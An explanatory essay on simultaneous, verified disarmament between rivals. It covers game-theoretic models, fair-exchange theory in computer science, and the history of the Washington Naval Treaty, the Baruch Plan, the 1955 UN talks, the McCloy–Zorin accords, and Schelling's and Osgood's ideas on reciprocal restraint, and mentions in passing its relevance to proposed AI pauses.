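# Simultaneous, verified disarmament between rivals: its logic, its history and its use in proposals to pause AI

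## The danger of disarming first and the ways to reduce it

In simultaneous, verified disarmament, two rivals give up weapons or halt a military programme in equal steps at the same time, while each watches the other do it. This addresses the danger of disarming alone. Two states may both prefer that neither had a certain weapon, yet keep building it because whichever disarms alone becomes vulnerable to the other. Governments have tried versions of this arrangement since the scrapping of battleships in 1922, and proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply it to a joint American and Chinese halt in advanced AI development.

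### Why neither side starts

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, has two simple models of this predicament. In both, two states each decide whether to show restraint or arm, without knowing what the other has decided. The numbers rank one state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
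| It arms, the rival restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself, the rival arms | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. Arming earns it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival arms. Both states reason this way, so both arm and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

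Swapping the top two payoffs gives the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit, which he likes less, but then the others get nothing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) matched each of the hunters' outcomes to one for states. From best to worst, a state's outcomes are joint disarmament, being the only one with arms, an arms race with a high risk of war, and being the only one without arms.

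Here a state benefits from restraint only if its rival is likely enough to show restraint too. If the rival does so with probability p, restraint brings an average payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and arming brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ ½. Two states that both prefer mutual disarmament to any other outcome will therefore both arm if each thinks the other is even slightly more likely to arm than not.

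The figure of one half assumes that the payoffs are evenly spaced, and real stakes seldom are. If disarming alone means conquest, and its payoff is −7 instead of 1, disarming makes sense only if the chance that the rival also disarms is at least nine in ten. Similarly, Jervis notes that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions.

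Jervis lists several reasons why a state might doubt a rival even when both prefer mutual disarmament to any other outcome. The rival may misunderstand the situation, act on impulse, or suspect a third party, and voicing such doubts makes them more reasonable. Leaders also cannot bind their successors. There is also the security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and provoke a response. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid the coasts and cut off the colonies of every other maritime state, whatever the British intended.

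Jervis found an example of the resulting way of thinking in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum discusses what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did. It favours building, and doesn't mention the possibility that neither country would build.

The risk of disarming first depends on which of the two games the rival is playing. In a stag hunt, a visible first step is safe, since a rival that sees it does best by following (a payoff of 4 against 3). In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets its 4 by staying armed. Either kind of rival has good reason to claim that it is playing a stag hunt. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate limits on weapons, notes that Germany and Japan cheated on their commitments between the world wars, and that governments often seek such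 limits to gain an advantage. Jervis adds that the British, thinking of the origins of the First World War, took Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

### What checking adds to acting together

Disarming simultaneously solves only part of the problem. It removes the interval in which one side has given up its weapons and the other has not begun, but each side is still just as tempted to promise restraint, make a show of it and keep arming. The two states in the table above already choose simultaneously, and in the prisoner's dilemma both still arm.

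Verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement) reduces that temptation if the honest side can act on what it learns. Suppose the honest side detects cheating with probability q, early enough to rearm before it is harmed, so that both sides get the mutual-arming payoff of 2. A cheat's expected payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is then 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q. When q exceeds one half, this is less than the 3 it would get from honest restraint. Detection also raises the honest side's expected payoff against a cheat from 1 to 1 + q.

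When q is 0.8, joint restraint yields 3, cheating 2.4, mutual arming 2, and restraint against a cheat 1.8, which is the order of payoffs in the stag hunt. Verification with a credible response has turned one game into the other, and it has also lowered the trust that restraint requires. Solving the inequality again shows that a state should restrain itself if the chance that its rival will do so is at least (1 − q)/q. This threshold is one quarter when q is 0.8 but two thirds when q is 0.6, so with mediocre inspection a state needs more confidence in its rival than it did in the plain stag hunt.

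A complying party's safety depends on whether it can respond early enough to a breakout, which is a party's secret or open move to rebuild or advance what an agreement restrains. The response window is the time the complying party has to respond before the breakout brings a lasting advantage. In that time, it must notice the breakout, decide what to do, and rebuild or restart its own programme. If a cheat needs twelve months to turn a secret programme into a decisive lead, a complying party that notices after four months, takes two to decide and restarts in three has three months to spare. If rebuilding takes eighteen months, it will be too late even if inspectors detect the breakout immediately.

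Jervis describes the same thing as a margin of time and error. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before acting, so it need not arm out of fear alone. But people can disagree about the size of the margin. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb held that the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead in developing it, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

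Because the rival has the same fear, a state can also gain by making its rival less vulnerable. According to Jervis, some American analysts argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. But a state that protects its rival loses some of its power to coerce it, and the rival may behave worse in other matters.

The bargain remains risky even with these precautions. Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, follows the analyst Kerry Kartchner in calling arms control a high-stakes gamble on a rival's restraint, in which a state often keeps fewer weapons than a strict assessment of the threat would advise and lets foreign inspectors look at sensitive sites. The case for accepting this risk is that an arms race between two frightened states is also a gamble.

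### How large each step should be

A state that cannot be sure of its rival can limit how much it risks at each step. Jervis, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, recommends breaking one large transaction into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before going on, and would gain little from a single betrayal compared with continued cooperation.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this helps. Each side has 100 weapons and has promised to destroy s of them at every step. One side secretly stops destroying, and the other finds out d steps late. The honest side has by then destroyed s weapons at the step where the cheating began and s more at each of the d steps that followed, so it has fallen behind by

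s(d + 1).

With steps of 10 weapons (s = 10) and immediate discovery (d = 0), the gap is 10 weapons. If discovery comes two steps late (d = 2), the gap is 30. Halving the step to 5 halves that gap to 15, if discovery still comes two steps late.

That proviso is easy to miss. Inspectors need days or months to detect cheating, and d counts steps, so shorter steps raise d. Suppose that each side is due to destroy ten weapons a month and that cheating comes to light after two months. The gap is 30 weapons. If they instead destroy five every half-month, discovery comes four steps late and the gap is 25. With one weapon every three days it is 21, and even smaller steps cannot bring it below 20, the number that the honest side destroys in the two months before it discovers the cheating. Smaller steps at an unchanged pace therefore reduce the gap rather little. To shrink it further, the parties have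 to disarm more slowly or detect cheating sooner.

The same gap also grows more dangerous as stocks fall. The following figures all assume steps of ten and discovery two steps late.

| Weapons on each side when cheating begins | Honest side at discovery | Cheat at discovery | Cheat's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 100 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 70 | 40 | 70 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 4 to 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | Sole possession |

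Weapons that a party hid before the count began have a similar effect. Ten hidden weapons add a tenth to an arsenal of 100, double an arsenal of ten, and give their owner a monopoly once both declared arsenals reach zero. The last steps are therefore the riskiest and need the most thorough inspection, even though inspectors have the least left to see by then.

One way to reduce the danger is to make the steps smaller as the stocks shrink. If each side destroys a tenth of its remaining weapons at each step, a side whose cheating is discovered two steps late will have about 1.4 times as many weapons as the other, whenever the cheating starts. But this schedule takes 22 steps to bring 100 weapons below ten, and it never reaches zero. The parties must eventually either destroy all their remaining weapons in one step or agree to stop at a small number that each can protect, where a few hidden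 weapons on the other side would matter less.

### Substitutes for a single instant

Destroying an arsenal takes time, and either side can stop halfway. The danger of disarming first therefore remains even if two governments give the order on the same day, or have their engineers cut the first missile on the same signal.

Computer scientists have studied a simplified form of this problem, called fair exchange. Two parties who distrust each other want to swap digital items, such as signatures on a contract, so that either both get what they want or neither does. According to *Fair Exchange*, a survey of the field by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, even these swaps cannot be truly simultaneous, because an item consists of several bits that take time to send, and a party can stop partway through.

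The survey recounts a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi that no procedure involving only the two parties can be fair. Suppose a fair procedure existed, as a series of messages back and forth. In some round, A first receives enough to have B's item. B distrusts A, so B will take part in that round only if it already has enough of A's item from an earlier one. But then B could have walked away after the earlier round with what it wanted, leaving A without B's item. Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* gives a shorter, intuitive argument that the parties begin where neither has the other's item, want to end where both do, and must pass through a state in which only one does.

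Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for synchronous systems, where messages arrive within a known time. Fair exchange is still impossible in these systems unless there is some participant whom all the others trust in advance, so the impossibility is not caused by slow or unreliable networks.

*Two Party Fair Exchange*, a preprint, claims a way around this problem by accepting high probability instead of certainty. The parties run a great many rounds, almost all of which fail without revealing anything. If one side breaks off at the round that succeeds, the other can still recover the item it was due by a long computation, which takes about a month in the paper's example. For this to work, both must know one party's computing power to within an order of magnitude. The cheated side is protected because it can complete the exchange alone, much as a cheated state is safe if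 it can rearm in time.

These theorems are about secrets, which a party cannot take back once it has sent them, and they prove nothing about treaties. Destroying a missile does not give it to the rival, and partial disarmament may be worth having even though a partial signature is worthless. But the theorems do show that going first remains a problem even when the parties can act at the speed of light. Better coordination of timing will therefore not solve the problem between states, and they need other ways to reduce the danger.

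The most obvious way to reduce the danger is to disarm in small steps. *Practical and Provably Secure Release of a Secret and Exchange of Signatures* (Damgård, 1995) describes how two parties can exchange secrets bit by bit, so that neither is ever more than one bit ahead. If one side breaks off, the other needs at most about twice as much computation to guess the rest. The conditions for this exchange carry over well to weapons. The receiver must be able to check every piece as it arrives, or it may find out only at the end that it has traded a real secret for garbage. Equal pieces must also be worth about the same to both parties, since half of one secret may give the whole away while half of the other gives nothing. And a party with much faster computers will finish first even from an equal position, just as a state with idle weapons factories would rearm first.

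Even with all of this in place, a small advantage remains. One contract-signing scheme, for example, releases secrets bit by bit. An analysis using PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a procedure is to reach a given state, found that the scheme always reached a point where the second mover had what it needed and the first mover did not.

A trusted third party can close the gap completely by collecting both items, checking them and handing them over. In Micali's version, the third party acts only when someone complains, and then completes the exchange without the cheat's cooperation. Pagnia and colleagues say that such a party must be trustworthy and available when needed. States can find inspectors who come close to this, but there is no authority above states that can make and enforce law, which is the starting point of Jervis's argument. Inspectors can report that a country has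 kept thirty missiles, but they cannot destroy those missiles over its objection, so they lack the most useful power of Micali's third party, which is to finish the exchange when one side cheats.

Another safeguard is a pledge or hostage, something a party deposits or leaves exposed and would lose by cheating. When Ethiopia asked in the 1970s for a guarantee that the neighbouring Territory of Afars and Issas would not join a hostile alliance after independence, a spokesman for the territory said the railway between them was guarantee enough, because the territory could not do without its revenue. Jervis, who tells the story, is sceptical of the general idea, at least for large economies, since trade did not prevent the First World War and the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second. A pledge also has to be worth more to its owner than successful cheating,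 and it is hard to think of one that valuable when cheating could bring lasting military dominance.

### How quickly each kind of restraint comes undone

If one party must still move first, Pagnia and colleagues say it should be the party whose item a trustee can cancel, since that party can recover its position if it gets nothing in return. For states, this makes the speed of reversal one of the main things to settle in any agreement, and that speed differs greatly between forms of disarmament.

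Larsen notes that an agreement may cover the amount, type, location or readiness of forces. He cites the theorist Hedley Bull, who used "disarmament" to mean reducing or abolishing weapons, and "arms control" to also include restraint in developing and using them.

Destroying weapons takes the longest to undo, because the owner has to build them again. A country that scraps its missiles but keeps the factory, the drawings and the engineers can rebuild sooner than one that gives those up too. Limiting weapons sets a ceiling on their numbers or types. It may not require destroying any, and a party with an open production line can begin to exceed the ceiling as soon as it decides to. Standing weapons down keeps them but takes them out of readiness, so undoing it takes as long as putting the parts and crews back in place. Pausing stops an activity, such as testing or development, but leaves the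 equipment, staff and knowledge in place, so an order to resume may be enough to end the pause.

A government worried about going first will prefer concessions it can quickly reverse, because it loses little if the rival does not follow. The rival, however, will give such concessions less weight for the same reason, and Pagnia and colleagues say that an exchange cannot count as fair if one party can take its own item back afterwards. Quick reversal shortens both the time a complying state needs to respond and the time a cheating state needs to break out, so its value depends on which it shortens more.

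Cheating also works differently under disarmament and under a pause. Once weapons have been destroyed, rebuilding them openly is slow and gives the other side time to respond, so the danger is hidden weapons. During a pause, a cheat may have nothing to hide except the work itself. It keeps working, and its lead grows every month it goes undetected, with no steps to limit the other side's loss.

This is a reason to start with pauses and stand-downs, while suspicion is high and mistakes must be easy to undo, and to destroy weapons only after inspectors have had time to count them. The drawback is that if both sides can return to readiness within days, the side that starts first in a crisis may be ready first, and both sides know it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the pressure to shoot first when a country must use its weapons or lose them. Partly stood-down forces could recreate that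 pressure as a race to restore them to readiness.

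## Timetables and the quarrel over inspection, 1922–1961

### Battleships on a schedule

In 1922 the five largest naval powers agreed to destroy part of their fleets on a common timetable. After the First World War the United States and Japan were both planning much bigger navies. Britain would once have outbuilt them, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the history blog Naval Gazing. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, called a conference in Washington in November 1921, and the powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty the following February.

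The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of Foreign Relations of the United States, lists the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each power could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including those still under construction. Each power also accepted a limit on the total tonnage of replacement ships.

| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling on replacements (tons) | Ratio |
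|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Matched steps left the fleets unequal. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage, but the United States, Britain and Japan promised to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. A fleet fights at a disadvantage far from its bases, so a smaller Japanese navy could still expect to match a larger one near home.

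The deadlines ran from 17 August 1923, when all five governments had deposited their ratifications, so no navy had to start disposing of ships before every government had committed itself. The owners had six months to make each condemned ship useless for war and eighteen months to finish disposing of it. Making it useless meant removing or destroying its guns, the revolving parts of its turrets, its fire-control instruments, ammunition, torpedoes and radio, and then either its conning tower and side armour or its main engines. The owner could then sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a gunnery target, but no power could keep more than one target at a time. No power could sell or give a warship to another navy.

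This two-part deadline shortened the most dangerous period. Breaking up a battleship takes a long time, but the ship is useless in battle once its guns and turrets are removed, and a yard would need a long time to put them back. The powers therefore had most of the safety of complete disarmament a year before the deadline for disposing of the last hull. They set a more lenient schedule for later replacements, under which an owner could keep an old ship until its successor was complete and then had six months to disable it.

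It is harder to say how much was actually scrapped. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a briefing from a publisher of naval wargames, puts the tonnage due for scrapping at over 1.6 million, a figure that includes both old and new ships. In November 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete. Each power could convert two of the hulls into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

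The treaty made no provision for inspectors. The powers could manage without them mainly because a battleship took years to build, in one of a few large shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. A rival would notice a forbidden ship years before it was finished and could start one of its own. The powers had also agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years, and to tell one another when they laid each keel and how large the ship would be, so the attachés could compare what they saw with what had been declared.

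The powers were probably also less tempted to cheat than usual, because they all stood to save money. The conference took up disputes over the Pacific and the Far East to make naval limits easier, according to a report in New Zealand's parliamentary papers.

Attachés could count ships but not weigh them, so each navy had to rely on the others' figures for displacement. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the number a power could build, so competition moved to cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 addressed this and required the powers to dispose of more battleships, though they could disarm some and keep them for training. Japan chose the *Hiei*, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. After the limits lapsed, Japan rebuilt the *Hiei* as a battleship and used it in the Second World War, which it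 could not have done if it had broken the ship up.

Any power could end the Washington treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan, which wanted equality with Britain and the United States, did so in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The following year Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship with nearly twice the tonnage the treaty had allowed for a single ship. Its rivals suspected that Japan was building very large battleships but did not learn how large until much later.

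### Control first or destruction first

Atomic bombs were harder for a rival to monitor than battleships, because a government could make and store them out of sight. In June 1946 only the United States had them. The financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the US government at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up. His speech became known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

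Baruch wanted an international authority to take charge of the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every dangerous atomic plant, license all other atomic work, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. The system would take effect in stages. Once it was working and the punishments for violators were set, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its remaining knowledge.

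He defended this order by arguing that governments had tried simply renouncing weapons before and had failed, and that a country about to give up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. That would leave no time for long debate, so he insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. International ownership would also make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out what it was for.

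Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that his plan would require states to ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Committees would meanwhile study how to exchange information and prevent harmful uses, and the veto would stay.

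Gromyko gave his reasons in a February 1947 speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). A full system of control, he said, would take a long time to work out even if the talks went well. If the ban had to wait for it, the United States would go on making bombs and using them to put pressure on others. States had already agreed to prohibit gas and germ warfare, and he saw no reason to treat atomic weapons, which were aimed mainly at cities, differently. A ban would also build confidence and make the details of control easier to settle. Abolishing the veto, he argued, would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were likely to cheat.

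During the transition, each plan protected the side that proposed it and exposed the other. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its mines and plants while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans then found the system inadequate and stopped, the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets and given up its own programme for nothing. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy all its atomic weapons in three months, with nobody in place to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The Americans would have kept their factories and scientists, so they could probably have rearmed sooner than anyone else, but only after noticing the danger.

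In a telegram published by the US State Department (1946), the American embassy in Moscow called the Soviet plan "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it avoided the basic question, which was inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes documents from Stalin's papers, reports a similar worry on the Soviet side. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a Soviet adviser, wrote privately that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved an addition calling for permanent international control and special inspection bodies, but the two sides still did not agree. At the end of the year the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from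 taking effect.

The same documents make it doubtful that Stalin would have accepted any sequence of steps. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman, the American president, would not give up atomic weapons either. If both judgments are right, each government was partly using the quarrel over sequence to refuse disarmament while appearing willing.

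Both sides nevertheless took the arguments about order seriously enough to change their positions. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed two conventions, one to ban atomic weapons and one to control atomic energy, that would come into force simultaneously, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand's collection. In November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, the American delegate John Hickerson told the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949) that under the plan the United States supported, nuclear fuel would leave American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment.

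They still could not agree, because they meant different things by control. Hickerson said that an international agency had to run the dangerous plants itself and inspect continuously, since a government that ran them could secretly divert explosive material. He argued that a ban without such control would be worse than no ban, because it would give an aggressor a head start and everyone else a false sense of security. The Czechoslovak delegate, Vladimír Clementis, replied that a majority dominated by the United States would run the agency and could hold back atomic power in the socialist countries. He thought the control the Soviet Union offered was surely better than none. Simultaneity had removed the argument over who should go first, but the two sides still disagreed about what had to be in place before either moved.

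### The reversals of 1955

By 1954 the negotiations had moved to a small United Nations subcommittee, in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada met behind closed doors. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted much of a British and French plan, including its ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also agreed that the ban on using nuclear weapons would take full effect only after the powers had made three-quarters of these reductions, whereas Gromyko had earlier proposed a three-month deadline.

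In the proposal, the Soviet government also admitted, unusually, that a state could hide the manufacture of nuclear weapons from international inspectors. It suggested guarding against surprise attack by stationing inspectors at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. A country preparing a major war would have to move troops and equipment through these places, even if nobody could find all its bombs.

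The Western delegates were encouraged, but the American government did not take up the offer. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July, President Eisenhower proposed instead that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. This became known as Open Skies. In September the American delegation placed a reservation on all its pre-summit positions, pending further study of inspection. It thereby withdrew its support from terms the Soviet Union had just moved towards.

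Open Skies put inspection first again, this time without any disarmament. Eisenhower could argue that each side would feel safer once it could see that the other was not preparing an attack, and that reductions would then be easier. Soviet leaders saw it as a plan for spying. Both had a point, because inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an attacker. This transparency–security trade-off did not affect the two countries equally. Hickerson had boasted in 1949 that every American petrol station gave out road maps, while his Soviet counterpart had apparently been pleased that foreign maps of the Soviet Union were inaccurate. The Americans would therefore have learned much more than the Soviets from an exchange of photographs.

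Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, asked why the talks failed when the two sides were so close. He used declassified American documents, including a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to Eisenhower that remained partly secret until 1989, and concluded that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. Evangelista calls this game Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers an arms race to joint disarmament. It is therefore neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

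Matched and verified steps do not work in Deadlock. Suppose a state values arming alone at 4, mutual arming at 3, joint restraint at 2 and disarming alone at 1. As before, let q be the probability that the other side detects cheating in time to rearm. Cheating then gives an average payoff of 4(1 − q) + 3q, or 4 − q. Even with perfect inspection (q = 1), this is 3, which is more than the 2 from joint restraint. Such a state would rather be caught cheating than keep the agreement, so better inspection would not make it comply.

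Evangelista's finding also counts against two theories of how rivals cooperate. One is tit for tat, in which a state starts by cooperating and then copies its rival's last move. The other is GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction), the psychologist Charles Osgood's plan of small announced concessions that invite a matching reply. In 1955 a large Soviet concession led the United States to withdraw rather than reciprocate. Tit for tat treats each state as a single player and so ignores domestic groups that press for more arms. GRIT, as Evangelista reads it, puts too much blame on individual leaders' mistrust. He thinks the coalitions inside each government mattered more, which implies that a rival's preferences may change when a different coalition takes charge.

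The evidence for American reluctance is stronger than the evidence for Soviet sincerity. Evangelista had the American government's internal papers, but for the Soviet side he relied more on published material and recollections, including Khrushchev's taped reminiscences and a defector's memoir. A government that expects its offer to fail risks little by making it generous. The United States drew back from its earlier positions that September, so nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have let the inspectors work.

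### Weapons destroyed and weapons kept

In 1961 the two governments tried to settle the principles before discussing another plan. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September. Relations were tense that summer. According to a Soviet record in the Digital Archive's *Problems of Disarmament* (1961), Khrushchev began a meeting with McCloy on 27 July by complaining that one of Kennedy's speeches amounted to an ultimatum. The Berlin Wall went up in August, and the moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in September. Yet on 20 September McCloy and Zorin issued the joint statement reproduced in the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *McCloy-Zorin Accords* (1961).

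The stated goal was general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the forces they needed for order at home and for a United Nations peace force. The more lasting part of the statement describes how to get there. States would disarm in agreed stages, each with a time limit, and balance the measures so that no state or group of states could gain a military advantage at any stage. Strict international control would apply from beginning to end, and inspectors would have unrestricted access, without a veto, to all places as necessary for effective verification.

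The rule for moving between stages addressed much of the 1946 dispute. A new stage would start only after a review had found that the states had carried out the last one and that any additional inspection needed for the next was ready. Disarmament could therefore begin before the system of control was complete, whereas Gromyko had complained that Baruch's plan would make it wait. No state would have to destroy weapons before there was a way to check that the others were doing so.

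The two governments had agreed that disarmament should be "balanced", but this was hard to apply because a missile, a bomber and an army division have no common unit, and a cut that looks equal on paper may hurt one side more. When they presented full draft treaties in 1962, the Soviet Union wanted to abolish all the means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, while the United States wanted to begin by cutting major armaments by 30 per cent. Each could say that its draft followed the principles. A note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records that Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, had warned that the agreement was only a statement of principles for future negotiations. The two sides had not even agreed on who should take part in those negotiations.

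They also left out a sentence McCloy wanted, which said that verification should cover the forces a state kept as well as the reductions it made, to ensure that the retained forces stayed within the agreed levels. McCloy explained its importance in a letter to Zorin on 20 September. Zorin replied the same day that his government supported control over disarmament but firmly opposed control over armaments. Under this position, inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed but not count those still in service.

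McCloy's case comes down to subtraction. If a state starts with S missiles, makes P more and destroys D, it has

S + P − D

left. Inspectors who see only the destruction know D. A state that declares 300 missiles and destroys 100 in front of them should have 200, but if it really started with 400, or went on making new ones, it may have 300 or more. Watching every one of the 100 burn would not reveal this.

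Zorin's objection also had merit. Inspectors who count the remaining missiles learn how many there are and where, which is useful to anyone planning to destroy them in a first strike. An American intelligence estimate dated 21 September 1961, the day after the joint statement, put the Soviet Union's force of missiles able to reach the United States at only 10 to 25 launchers. Soviet leaders had been claiming much greater strength. An early count would have exposed their bluff and removed some of the protection that secrecy gave to a small force. The Soviet Union did not accept extensive on-site inspection of its missile forces until the late 1980s.

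Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, had drawn a curve to suggest how much inspection each stage of disarmament needs. It starts low and rises as arsenals shrink, because a few hidden weapons matter more when little else is left, and inspectors still have the whole country to search.

The curve suggested a compromise between McCloy and Zorin. Inspectors could see little at first and more as the forces shrank. The Soviet Union most needed secrecy at the start, when a few hidden missiles would matter least to the United States. Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed a method that fits this idea. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons in each. At every stage, the other side would choose more zones to inspect, and those zones would then stay open to inspection.

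If one of ten zones is open to inspection, a state that hides missiles in a single zone has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, assuming that inspectors find whatever is there. If three zones are open, the chance is 30 per cent, or 53 per cent if the state has spread the missiles over two zones. The state does not know in advance which zones the other side will pick, so it has a reason to declare all its missiles honestly. Most of its secrets are safe in the early stages, when few zones are open.

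The compromise is vulnerable at the start, because a state that expects thorough inspection later can use the lightly inspected years to move weapons out of the declared stock. Inspectors who never counted the original force will have trouble noticing. The curve is also steepest near zero, where missing even one weapon could matter. The Soviet government had already conceded in May 1955 that inspectors could not be sure of finding every bomb.

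## Matched steps without a treaty, 1958–1964

### Restraint by example

When McCloy and Zorin began their talks in June 1961, their governments had gone more than two and a half years without testing a nuclear weapon, though neither had signed anything that required this. The economist Schelling took this moratorium as a model in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960). Instead of arguing about what both sides should do, a government could do it, let the other side know it would like to continue, and stop if the other did nothing comparable.

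Each side refrains from testing because it expects that its own tests would lead the other to test, so neither has to trust the other. Schelling thought a signed treaty would rest mainly on the same expectation. He admitted that the United States had no right to inspect Soviet territory and so could not be sure that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. He thought it probably had, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise.

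A limit that nobody writes down has to be simple. If each government chose for itself which sizes of bomb to stop testing, and at which altitudes, the two would be unlikely to choose the same limits or limits that both thought equivalent. A complete stop is easier to recognise and harder to erode, but it may suit one side better than the other, and there is no negotiation to correct the imbalance. The rival must also understand the purpose of a step without a written agreement to explain it. If the United States moved its missiles into submarines, where they would survive a surprise attack and so need not be fired in a hurry, Soviet planners might see only more missiles.

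That example also shows how far Schelling had moved from disarmament. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with the political scientist Morton Halperin, defined arms control as all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence if it comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. Under this definition, two rivals that both buy safer missiles are practising arms control, even if they end up with more missiles.

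Rivals may also practise it by letting each other know how many missiles they have. Schelling imagined a country that feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles. If the country knows that the rival has 100, it needs only 51. If it fears that the rival may have 400, it will want at least 201. By the same rule, the rival's 100 are then too few, so ignorance alone has started a race that neither side needed. Schelling saw, though, that sharing such evidence runs into the transparency–security trade-off.

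### Osgood's rules

Charles Osgood, the psychologist who devised GRIT, saw grounds for hope in the arms race itself. Each side answered the other's hostile moves promptly and in kind, so he thought it might answer friendly ones the same way. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he gave an example from earlier that year. He said that newspaper editorials in both countries portrayed the other side differently after a Soviet gesture over a captured American RB-47 aircraft and Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had ended.

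An essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several of the rules in Osgood's 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Under these rules, a government publicly announces each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, so that the rival knows how to interpret the step and the government would be embarrassed to back out. The first steps are small, and later ones become riskier only as the rival reciprocates. The government carries out each step on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return. It continues the series for a considerable time, even if the rival ignores it or trouble breaks out elsewhere, because a rival that suspects a trick is unlikely to change its mind after a single gesture.

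In each announcement, the government invites the rival to reply in whatever form it chooses. The steps should take place in different regions and cover science, trade, law and culture as well as weapons, and the rival should not be able to guess the next one before it is announced. Throughout, the government keeps the nuclear forces it would need to retaliate, which is why Osgood thought it could take small risks. Osgood's 1980 list of ten criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first, according to the arms-control researcher Bidgood.

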